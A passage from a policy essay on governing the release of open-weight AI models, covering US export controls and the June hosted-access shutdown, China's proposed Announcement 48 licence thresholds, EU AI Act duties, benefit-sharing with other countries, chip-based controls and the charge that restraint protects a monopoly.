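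Export rules fit hosted access poorly because the user never sees the weights. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and had said that potential access to technology was not in itself a release. The Commerce Department might argue that the risk of distillation makes access equivalent to release. The essay counters that a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

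The letter to Anthropic had other weaknesses. BIS used a procedure that lets it privately tell a single company that it needs a licence. It cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls.

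The government's legal position on services may be getting stronger. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the November rule a significant exception to the old guidance on cloud computing. It also notes that BIS had asked Congress for a new statute on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The House has passed such a bill. But the rule and the bill deal with rented chips, so they don't settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

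Publication is the hardest of the three to stop. Section 734.7 of the export regulations excludes technology and software that anyone can obtain and share without restriction. The essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on this exclusion. That seems doubtful, since the company had never distributed the weights of either model. A developer that posts its weights publicly has a much better claim to the exclusion.

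These powers are almost the opposite of what an access bargain would require. The government would need to prevent publication while keeping hosted access running, but the regulations exempt publication, and officials have already used them, on doubtful authority, to shut down hosted access.

BIS could try to change the exclusion by writing an exception for model weights above a threshold. Firearms rules provide a precedent. Since 2020, files that a machine can use directly to make certain gun parts have remained under export control even when someone has posted them online. BIS would then have to defend the exception for weights against free-speech challenges under the First Amendment.

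The nearest precedent comes from encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing encryption software online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, finding that the source code was protected expression and that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, meaning that he needed official permission before speaking. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court reached a new decision.

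A court might not extend this reasoning to model weights, because nobody can read hundreds of billions of numbers the way programmers read source code to learn how something works. The government could argue that it was regulating what the model does. A developer could answer that researchers study weights directly, and that much of what a language model produces is text.

The government's reason for the ban would matter too. Officials would have a strong argument for stopping a model's release if tests showed that it could help a novice make a biological weapon. Their argument would be much weaker if the model were harmless and they withheld it only to give diplomats something to trade. A release threshold based on bargaining value would therefore be harder to impose by law than one based on danger.

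The government could not easily use sanctions law to get around this, because the Berman Amendment prevents the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". Legion Legaltech has argued that the amendment protects Fable 5 and its answers, and a developer forbidden to publish its model's weights could make the same argument.

Congress could pass a law that specifies which models it covers, sets the threshold and provides for appeals. Anthropic says it supports giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process. Such a law would be easier to defend than a confidential letter, though the First Amendment would still apply. An agreement by a company not to publish would avoid most of the constitutional problem, unless the company agreed only because officials threatened to withhold something it needed.

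Enforcement would have to happen before publication or through the businesses that distribute and run the model afterwards. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy points to Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A ban that covered these companies would keep a dangerous model away from most ordinary American businesses.

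It wouldn't stop a foreign ministry from using a site abroad. An American law against publication would bind Meta and Amazon, but not the companies that currently determine the lag, which answer to the governments of China and, in Mistral's case, France.

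## Chinese and European rules on releasing weights

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of the country's strongest models. The proposal, Announcement 48, could bind Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai with a single rule. That would be a large step towards restraint, though restraint achieves little if the developer quickest to release its models does not take part. Mistral is subject to the European Union's AI Act, which has special provisions for open models.

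### The three marks

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In July 2025, the ministries MOFCOM and MOST added methods for making lithium-ion batteries (*Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, 2025). According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, recent additions have mostly been technologies whose production China dominates, which gives it leverage over other countries.

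Announcement 48 would ban the export of six AI technologies and require licences for 17 more, as the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explains. One of the 17 is the core technology of large models. This includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and architecture. A developer would need a licence to export any of it if the model reached one of three marks:

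- *Training compute:* at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the American diffusion rule.
- *Size:* at least 2 trillion parameters.
- *Rank:* a place in the world's top ten.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations by 20 October. The largest training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of that number. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had passed the threshold of 2 trillion parameters. Chinese developers often use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a small part of the network works on any given task. Such models need little computing for their size, so the parameter threshold covers models that the operations threshold would miss. But a developer could avoid the parameter threshold by keeping a model just under 2 trillion.

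The third mark is the vaguest. A model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety or training efficiency. The draft doesn't specify whose rankings count, and rankings often differ.

Other entries could cover a model that reached none of the three thresholds. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a ban on exporting large models trained on China's "core data" and a licence requirement for those trained on its "important data". Important data covers information whose leak might endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe an exception for models in which such data make up no more than 0.1 per cent, if the developer also meets safety conditions.

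Accounts differ on how these entries fit together. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) applies the size threshold only to models trained on important data. The law firms Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat size and training data as separate tests, so a model with 2 trillion parameters would need a licence whatever its training data. Their reading is safer because they went through the draft entry by entry.

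The draft would also ban exports of AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to escape detection, if the AI met certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. This is the AI entry that comes closest to a release threshold based on danger.

### Registration now, licences later

The licence requirement doesn't appear to be in force yet. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and soon afterwards an opinion article in the state-run Global Times (2026) still described the additions as proposed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, also describes them as proposed, although the firm seems to have written it during the consultation.

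Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let it pass into foreign ownership or control. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example. The duty to register also covers exports that companies had begun but not finished by then, and it will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. Registration gives the ministry information about exports and is separate from the proposed licence.

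It is less clear whether a developer must register before posting weights on a public website. An open licence authorises foreigners to use the model, but there is no named customer and usually no signed contract. ChinaTalk points out that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open releases. For now, companies have to decide for themselves whether to register.

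The rule on foreign control makes it harder for a developer to avoid any Chinese limits on publication by moving its headquarters abroad. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk expects similar deals to need an export licence in future.

### What the draft leaves free

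The commerce ministry answered questions about the draft the day it appeared, in a statement reprinted by ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site. A restricted model would be treated differently depending on how its developer took it abroad.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Shares technology that is already public | No control |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licence |
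| Sells use of the model through an API, app or website | No control |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | No control |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Installs the model in a foreign customer's data centre | Licence |

An automatic licence would let an export go ahead almost as soon as the company reported it. But the ministry has not published all the details, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat the arrangement as an exemption already in force. Akin says it would cover only restricted technologies, so it would not help a developer publish a banned one.

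The first two rows of the table apply at different times. The controls don't cover weights that are already public, but a developer needs a licence to publish them in the first place. A developer that published without a licence would presumably break the law, though everyone else could keep copying the weights.

In June the American government cut off hosted access to two models but did not restrict published weights. The Chinese draft would do roughly the reverse by letting companies sell hosted access freely and giving the state a say over releasing weights. An access bargain needs both, but the ministry proposes to approve open releases automatically.

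### Kimi K3 and a smaller DeepSeek model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, well above the second mark, and would probably have met the third too. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched programming leaderboard within a day of its launch on 16 July.

The draft would still not restrict the published model. Moonshot AI released the weights on 27 July, along with a technical report and the main training infrastructure, according to Xinhua (2026), China's state news agency. All of this was public before the ministries announced anything. Moonshot AI might need a licence to share unpublished material, such as a checkpoint, with a foreign partner. It would also need a licence to publish a successor of the same size, but would receive it automatically under the present proposal.

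None of DeepSeek's models has reached 2 trillion parameters or 10²⁶ operations, so one could qualify only under the rank threshold. A cheap DeepSeek model might fall outside the top ten for general performance and still qualify because so many programmers use it.

Akin notes that a model's rank is assessed at the time of export, which may leave a gap. Nobody has used or independently ranked a model that its developer has not yet released. If DeepSeek published a model's weights on the day it launched, the model might not meet the third mark before export. Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, and the leaderboards had ranked it by then. To close the gap, regulators would have to test models before release or accept the developer's own results.

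The gap may not matter for long, because ChinaTalk expects the next models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai to pass 2 trillion parameters. It also points out that developers have a reason to publish such models before the rule becomes final, since the rule would not cover public technology. The draft could therefore shorten the lag for a while, even if the final rule later lengthened it.

### A brake, a lever or a register

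The Straits Times expects the controls to hamper Chinese developers because they keep training larger models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If the threshold stayed at 2 trillion, it would eventually cover most leading Chinese models. But the ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the list, so it might raise the threshold as models grow.

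Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

All this came after the draft, but the draft may not have caused it. Z.ai carried out security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before Announcement 48. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, which gave every Chinese developer a reason to worry about its reputation. Alibaba may have decided it could earn more by hosting its best model.

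Even if the draft prompted the changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI still published the weights, so the changes had little effect on the access premium.

Others see the draft as a source of leverage. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is showing it could shut off the supply of open models, but is not doing so. A commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 (2026) welcomes the list as a counterweight to American chip controls, with each country now holding something the other wants. China set a precedent in 2020, when it added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

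The ministry's answers also hint at leverage by promising easier technology exports for cooperation among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* observes that an institution able to spread a resource can also ration it. If China restricted access to its strongest weights but supplied them to members, it would need only to require that members accept limits on their AI to have an access bargain of its own.

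The official account is more modest. According to the ministry's statement in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, open-source exports could proceed once registered. Chinese analysts in another of the newspaper's reports, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), call the revision routine. In ChinaTalk's view, the registration system will give officials better data for deciding what to license.

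Before the draft appeared, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wanted both openness and control and hadn't decided how to balance them. In a speech that July, Xi Jinping had encouraged open source and also called for security and controllability. Around the same time, Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai) about export controls that might limit transfers of weights.

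The text of the draft fits the official account best, because a licence granted automatically doesn't restrict anyone. But the draft also creates a licensing system that officials could later make stricter by narrowing the automatic route. The threat of doing so may be useful to them even if they never carry it out. If a developer asks to publish a covered model and has to wait, that will be better evidence of whether the rules restrict open release than any statement about openness.

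In the worked example, each month of lag is worth 25 units. If Chinese officials began delaying every leading domestic release by two months, the value of a permanent offer of access would rise from 100 units to 150. But if Mistral could publish an equally good model after five months, the value would rise only to 125. A state would also have to allow for the chance that China would drop the delays, perhaps as part of a trade deal unrelated to AI safety.

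### What the EU asks of open models

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the models. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

A developer of a free and open-source model is exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, the developer must license the model so that people can use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights along with information about the architecture and use. Article 54 also exempts such developers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. The duties on copyright and training data still apply.

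The exemptions end if the model has "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. Article 51 presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can designate other models. The developer must notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyber attacks. These duties apply whether the weights are open or closed.

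The European threshold for training compute is a tenth of the Chinese one. The largest Chinese training runs use about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the Chinese one. A Chinese developer that offers such a model in Europe has duties under the European rules, but the threat of a fine may not persuade a company that earns little there to comply.

How the rules treat Mistral's Large 4 depends on how much computation was used to train it. A common rule of thumb estimates this by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data, and then by six. A hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, would take 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations and just pass the threshold. Large 4 may not qualify for the open-source exemptions in any case, because Mistral requires hosting companies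 to get a separate licence.

Losing the exemptions would give Mistral more work but would not stop it from publishing its weights. The Act contains no general ban on releasing the weights of models with systemic risk, and developers do not need a licence before release. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this is of little use more than a day after open weights are released, because others can keep using the copies they have downloaded.

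The duty to reduce systemic risks might have more effect. If tests showed that a model could carry out a serious cyber attack and that users could easily remove its safeguards, Mistral would struggle to show that releasing it was safe. But the duty wouldn't stop Mistral from releasing a harmless model that removed the access premium. The EU would need another legal basis to prevent that, and a reason strong enough to justify damaging one of Europe's few leading AI companies.

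### A common rule for the United States and China

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, but it is unclear whether they have used it to discuss open weights. They at least have an opening to do so, because China's commerce ministry said in its October statement that China wants to work with other countries on the risks of AI technology spreading and escaping control.

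The framework by Tse and colleagues could supply part of a common standard, although it sets no thresholds. Any agreement would need to cover Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework. Homeland Security News Wire reports that a Chinese standards body has also begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models.

Cyber attacks look like the easiest place to start. China's draft would ban exports of AI that writes adaptive malicious code, and the American government restricted Claude Fable 5 because it could find flaws in software. The two governments could agree on a test, such as a simulated attack on a company network, and each require its own developers to withhold the weights of any model that scored above a set level. They would first have to agree who would run the test, since neither would readily give the other an unreleased model.

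Compliance would be fairly easy to check. Inspectors may struggle to find a secret training run, but the other government could download and test a published model the day it came out. By then the weights could not be recalled, so the agreement would rely on the fear of a penalty. A government could also claim that thieves had leaked the model.

A broader rule that covered even harmless models, to protect the access premium, would be much harder to negotiate. American companies that sell hosted access would gain customers, while Chinese companies would lose their main way of attracting users abroad. China would want something in return, probably American chips. But more chips would help Chinese developers build stronger closed models and offer them worldwide through an API. A state considering the American bargain would then have no free model near the frontier, but it could still turn to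 a Chinese hosted service with fewer conditions.

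## Open release as benefit-sharing with other countries

A rule that withheld harmless models to keep negotiated access valuable would deny them to everyone who could have used them, including countries that would refuse a bargain and countries that would never be offered one. Supporters of open release see it as a way of sharing AI's benefits in its own right. In their view, such a rule withholds a benefit so that providers can offer it in a bargain.

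An example with invented numbers shows how the objection could hold. Suppose the best closed model is worth 100 units a year to a state and the best free model is worth 95. The state would lose 8 units by accepting the bargain's limits, which would leave it with 92, so it refuses and uses the free model. Developers then agree to hold back their strongest models, and the best free one is now worth only 88. The state now signs, but it is 3 units a year worse off than before developers held anything back. A neighbour that still refuses is 7 units a year worse off.

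In this example, restraint makes refusal worse for the state without improving the offer. The state could still be better off if it gains more than 3 units from the limits other countries accept. But anyone who proposes restraint has to look for that gain in safety, because the access itself doesn't provide it.

### What a country can do with the weights

Most open-weight models carry no licence fee, and a government that has the weights can adapt them to its own languages and paperwork and keep citizens' records on machines inside the country. Financial Express' *Claude Fable FOMO?*, a guide to open models for Indian readers, gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, which supports 201 languages and has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A smaller version runs on a single high-end graphics card.

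Fear of the developer's home government matters less once the model runs locally. The French telecoms company Orange compares running a Chinese model on European machines to buying a painting in China and bringing it home, according to Zawya's *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, which carries a Reuters report. The model sends nothing back to its maker. (It may still have hidden faults or biases, which a painting doesn't.)

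Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes three cases from outside the large technology companies. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that works on a phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code.

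Mozilla campaigns for open AI and presumably chose cases that show it in a good light. The cases are good arguments against a ban on open models in general. They provide little evidence about a release threshold near the frontier, because a model that fits on a phone would fall far below it and the Swiss consortium trained its own model.

Evidence about the strongest open models comes mostly from companies. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, saw its gross margin fall from about 50 per cent to minus 50 per cent by June because of what it paid for AI models. It was then spending about 150 dollars to provide every 100 dollars' worth of service. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3. A higher price or fewer heavy users would also have raised the margin, so the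 switch may not explain the whole recovery. Still, Kimi K3 may have saved Harvey a lot of money, and it is the kind of model developers would withhold under restraint.

Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that open-weight models handled 56 per cent of the tokens passing through Vercel's AI Gateway in August, while the average price per token fell by 23.2 per cent. The gateway lets programmers send requests to many different models. Its figures cover only one company's customers and give tokens used to sort emails the same weight as tokens used on hard problems. Those customers also use the open models on other companies' servers, so they benefit from competition between hosting companies but don't have a copy that nobody else can switch off.

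This report has no comparable figure for a health service or a school system. Open models may also save such users less money than the word "free" suggests. Mozilla put the best open model's price in September at 60 per cent of the closed leader's, when the open model trailed by three points on the Artificial Analysis index.

### The argument that restriction moves the risk

In *The Open Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes argues that restricting open weights could make the world less safe as well as less equal. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts by noting that few countries have the machines to train a leading model. According to his sources, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the graphics chips AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China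 has about 15 per cent.

For the rest, Gomes argues, downloading a trained model is one of the few ways to get an AI system they can control. If that route closes and nothing replaces it, he expects three things to happen:

1. People use AI through informal channels that nobody oversees.
2. Governments and companies depend more on foreign cloud services.
3. Demand moves to providers outside Western regulation.

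Gomes argues that this matters even though AI is getting cheaper. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. But in his view, a country that buys cheap answers through an API still can't train a model or decide how it behaves, so it has only replaced a shortage of chips with dependence on a platform.

The evidence that restriction displaces risk is weaker. Gomes cites an American investigation into a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that some buyers evade chip controls, but not what share of demand they represent, and the controls may have stopped many others. He also cites the growth of Hugging Face to more than two million public models, but that happened while developers could publish freely, so it can't show what people would do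 under restrictions.

His third piece of evidence is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that employees in their organisations were using banned public AI tools. Those employees had an alternative they could easily open in a browser, whereas a ministry that wanted a withheld frontier model might have none nearly as good. All three findings make displacement plausible, but none comes from a case in which developers or governments restricted weights.

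Proponents of an access bargain could also use Gomes's distinction between restriction without an alternative and restriction combined with monitored cloud services and subsidised access. He expects the second approach to keep more activity where somebody can audit it, though people who want to avoid oversight would still leave. An access bargain that offered good hosted models to many countries would look much like this second approach. His warning applies most strongly to a bargain in which developers withhold models before the promised access exists.

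### Putting the controls on chips

Gomes himself prefers to let the weights circulate and govern the machines that run them. He builds on FlexHEG, a proposal to fit AI chips with a tamper-proof enclosure and a small extra processor. The processor would check that people used the chip within agreed rules. It could prove, for example, that a training run had stayed below some limit without revealing the model. He suggests starting with three rules:

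- *Records.* The chips produce a signed record of any training run above a set amount of computing.
- *Single instances.* Models near the frontier run only on approved installations, and nobody can copy them without permission.
- *Check-ins.* The chips regularly confirm that they comply. If they miss a deadline, their abilities are restricted until they do.

The second rule is hard to reconcile with open weights. If a model runs only on approved installations, a state can't download it and start work, even if the developer has published the weights. For frontier models, Gomes's scheme therefore looks more like a licence to use the weights than like open release. It also brings back much of the risk that access will be withdrawn. A government that relied on a free model could have its chips throttled after a missed check-in, and its only way around this would be to use older hardware.

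Gomes sees the danger and proposes requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, so that no single government or chip company could act alone. Regional bodies such as the African Union would do the checking, and public logs would record every decision. These arrangements would make an arbitrary shutdown less likely. But he also cites a warning that even allied countries might avoid chips that someone else could switch off remotely.

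The controls would take effect slowly in any case. Chips already in data centres would run for years without them, and small models need no special chips. The protected computing systems now available mostly use ordinary processors. In one set of tests Gomes cites, graphics chips ran models about 12 times as fast as ordinary processors on average, so a frontier model would be very slow under such protection. Until the new chips are common, a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous model can't rely on hardware to contain it.

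### What recipient countries ask for and build

International bodies have asked for wider access without settling what form it should take. Dennis and colleagues note that the UN's AI Advisory Body supports benefit-sharing to promote sustainable development and self-determination. A subsidised hosted service could do a great deal for development but less for self-determination, because another country would decide how the model behaves and whether it stays available. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, updated its AI principles in 2024 to encourage investment in open-source tools, with attention to emerging economies.

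Dennis and colleagues point out that using benefits to put pressure on a recipient is bad for self-determination but may be good for a state pursuing geopolitical goals. Negotiators want access to be conditional because it gives them this leverage, and some recipients don't want conditions for the same reason.

India is paying to produce open-weight models as well as using other countries'. Das and Aryan (2026), in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, report that developers launched four foundation models (general models that others can adapt) at the country's AI summit in early 2026, all from the government's IndiaAI programme. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* lists the programme's support for 12 projects. Nearly half of it, 10.6 billion rupees (about 110 million dollars), goes to BharatGen, a consortium led by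 the technology institute IIT Bombay, to build open-weight models that work in many languages.

Indian business leaders disagree about what to prioritise in AI. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wants organisations to consider smaller models, including domestic and open ones. Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of Infosys, expects more value from useful applications than from racing to build the largest models, according to Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models*. Open weights suit both plans, since application builders can start from a published model.

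But some Indian agencies also wanted the best closed model. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* reports that they received early access to Mythos in June 2026 and were testing it for security work. Paras Chopra, who founded the Indian research laboratory Lossfunk, called building a model of that class "a compute and funding game", and India has far fewer chips than the leading laboratories. A government can support open models for most of its work and still have reason to bargain for access to a closed model that it can't download or build itself.

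### The June shutdown as a test

When Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of an order from the American government, foreign users saw that their access could be taken away. If they valued permanent access highly, some of them would probably have switched to another supplier.

Governments mostly complained and promised to build more at home. The European Commission's spokesman said that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners, and called the episode another reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty (Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said nobody should hold the "kill switch" to Europe's critical infrastructure (dts Nachrichtenagentur's *EU-Kommissarin kritisiert US-KI-Exportbeschränkungen* (2026)). But the shutdown can't have caused the Commission's laws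 on cloud services and chips, which it had already presented at the start of June (Swissinfo's *Bruselas*).

AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also raised sovereignty and pointed to a 1.1-billion-pound investment in AI chips. In India, a senior official told Das and Aryan that the government would seek to restore access through diplomacy. One would expect that from a state that valued the hosted model and had no equally good replacement. The government had chosen India's 12 national projects earlier in the year, so they don't count as a response, despite Business Today's headline.

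Companies had often protected themselves already. Executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software firm ChapsVision told Reuters a few days later that they used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Siemens, for example, used DeepSeek and Qwen alongside Nvidia's Nemotron. Reuters did not report that any of the four had switched. For ChapsVision, sovereignty means having a credible alternative ready if a key service is cut off.

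The traffic figures don't show a rush to leave either. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55 per cent in January to 33 per cent in June. Most of that fall probably came before the shutdown began on 12 June, and Dawn also mentions the rising cost of closed models.

It was a fairly weak test, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. New sessions moved to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, so customers could keep working without leaving Anthropic. Access then returned within three weeks. Pankit Desai, who runs the Indian security company Sequretek, said that losing Fable 5 would hardly matter to his business but that losing Mythos 5 was a setback. No open model could fully replace Mythos 5, so permanent access to a weaker model would not have solved his problem.

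Keeping an open model in reserve can still make it safer for a state to accept hosted access. In the earlier example, 10 units of harm from a sudden withdrawal cut the offer's value from 16.7 units to 8.3. If an installed open model reduced that harm to 2 units, the offer would be worth 15. A tolerable open model is enough to make the state less vulnerable to the provider, while a good one would also lower the access premium. An access bargain may therefore work better if developers keep publishing models somewhat behind the frontier.

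Some Europeans drew the opposite lesson from the shutdown and wanted firmer contracts. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute told journalists that Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by threats over trade. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* contrasts his view with that of Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin, who wants Europe to develop and run its own models. Röttger's proposal is a kind of access bargain, except that Europe would offer investment rather than limits on AI. The Dong-Ilbo column *Who controls access to AI?* (2026) makes a similar suggestion for South Korea. It recommends domestic models and several suppliers, but also a role in the industry that others can't do without, like the one the Netherlands has through the chip-equipment maker ASML.

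### What an unconditional gift leaves out

A state can download an open model without promising anything in return, and so can hostile armies and criminal groups. But if developers stop releasing their strongest models openly, every country loses access to a better free model, including the many countries whose promises would add little safety. Suppose the limits worth having would come from 5 countries, and 95 others would each lose 7 units of benefit a year. Those limits would have to be worth more than 665 units a year to the world just to make up for that loss.

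Providers could reduce the loss by giving the 95 countries good hosted access without conditions. Those countries could then use a better model, though they could lose access later. But the other 5 would ask why they had to accept limits for something their neighbours got without conditions, and the providers could answer only by offering them more, such as chips. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with less contentious help, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications for development goals, which doesn't require anyone to publish or withhold a frontier model.

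Developers may also stop releasing open models. A state can keep a published model forever, but it has no claim on the next one. If the frontier moves 15 points a year, a copy that trails by 5 points today will trail by 35 in two years. Octave Klaba, who heads the French cloud company OVHcloud, said in June that only Chinese models were left in open source because the Americans had moved to closed ones. That was out of date by October. *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that several Western companies had released open models within a week. Because the supply of open models can shrink and recover this quickly, it is a poor basis for a ten-year plan.

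In The Decoder's report, Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen says he wants Europe to have several model developers of its own, because nobody should count on commercial companies to keep publishing weights. Governments may also restrict open release. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that if Mythos-level models are considered risky, China won't want them to be open either. In that case, open release would no longer give other countries models at the level where closed models offer the most benefit. A state that had relied on open releases would get no new model and would have no contract entitling it to one.

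### Open release, hosted access and licensed transfer

A developer can also take a middle option between publishing a model and hosting it, by sending the weights to an approved body under a licence. Belfield's allied project could work this way. There also seems to be some commercial interest. Zawya reported that, according to the IT company Capgemini, most AI providers were adapting their offers beyond remote access to ease European worries about dependence.

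| | Open release | Hosted access | Licensed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the recipient | Machines, power and staff; usually no fee | Payment for use, unless subsidised | Machines, staff and security, and probably a fee |
| Recipient's control | Can adapt the model and keep all data at home | Provider sets the rules and may see requests | Can run the model at home, within the licence |
| Permanence | Keeps the copy, with no right to a successor | Ends when the provider or its government decides | May keep working after a dispute, unless the hardware can disable it |
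| Conditions | None beyond the public licence | Provider can withdraw access after a breach | Provider can refuse later versions after a breach |

A licensed transfer would have protected a foreign bank from the June shutdown, because the weights would have been on its own machines. The provider would keep most of its leverage even though it couldn't shut off that copy, because it could still withhold later models. In the worked example, if a state broke the agreement and kept its copy, free models would catch up in four months. The copy's remaining advantage would be worth only about 0.8 units, compared with 100 for permanent access to each new model.

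The greater danger is a leak, which would in effect release the weights openly. A state that keeps an old copy for itself does the bargain little harm. If 20 countries hold the weights and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 33 per cent a year. A provider could send weights to a few well-guarded institutions at much lower risk, but the countries it left out would still need hosted access or a free model.

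## The charge that restraint protects a monopoly

A company that sells hosted access can charge more when its customers have no good free alternative. Critics therefore distrust the safety arguments such companies make against open weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among those who warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up shielding the largest companies from competition.

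An access bargain is more open to this charge than an ordinary safety rule. To protect the access premium, developers would have to withhold even harmless models from open release, and monopolists similarly keep a product scarce to get better terms for it. The provider would ask states for limits on AI rather than money, but it could also use the scarcity to charge everyone else more.

### Motive and effect

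In an earlier invented example, a free model forced a rival to cut its price from 10 dollars a month to 5. Suppose the rival has 10 million subscribers, and the free model's developer agrees to withhold later versions. Once the old version is out of date, the rival can go back to charging 10 dollars, which would cost its subscribers an extra 600 million dollars a year. This would happen even if everyone who asked for restraint cared only about safety.

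A rule can do good even when its supporters profit from it. DuPont, then the largest maker of CFCs, stood to gain from selling substitutes when it backed international limits in 1986. The Montreal Protocol, adopted the following year, still protected the ozone layer.

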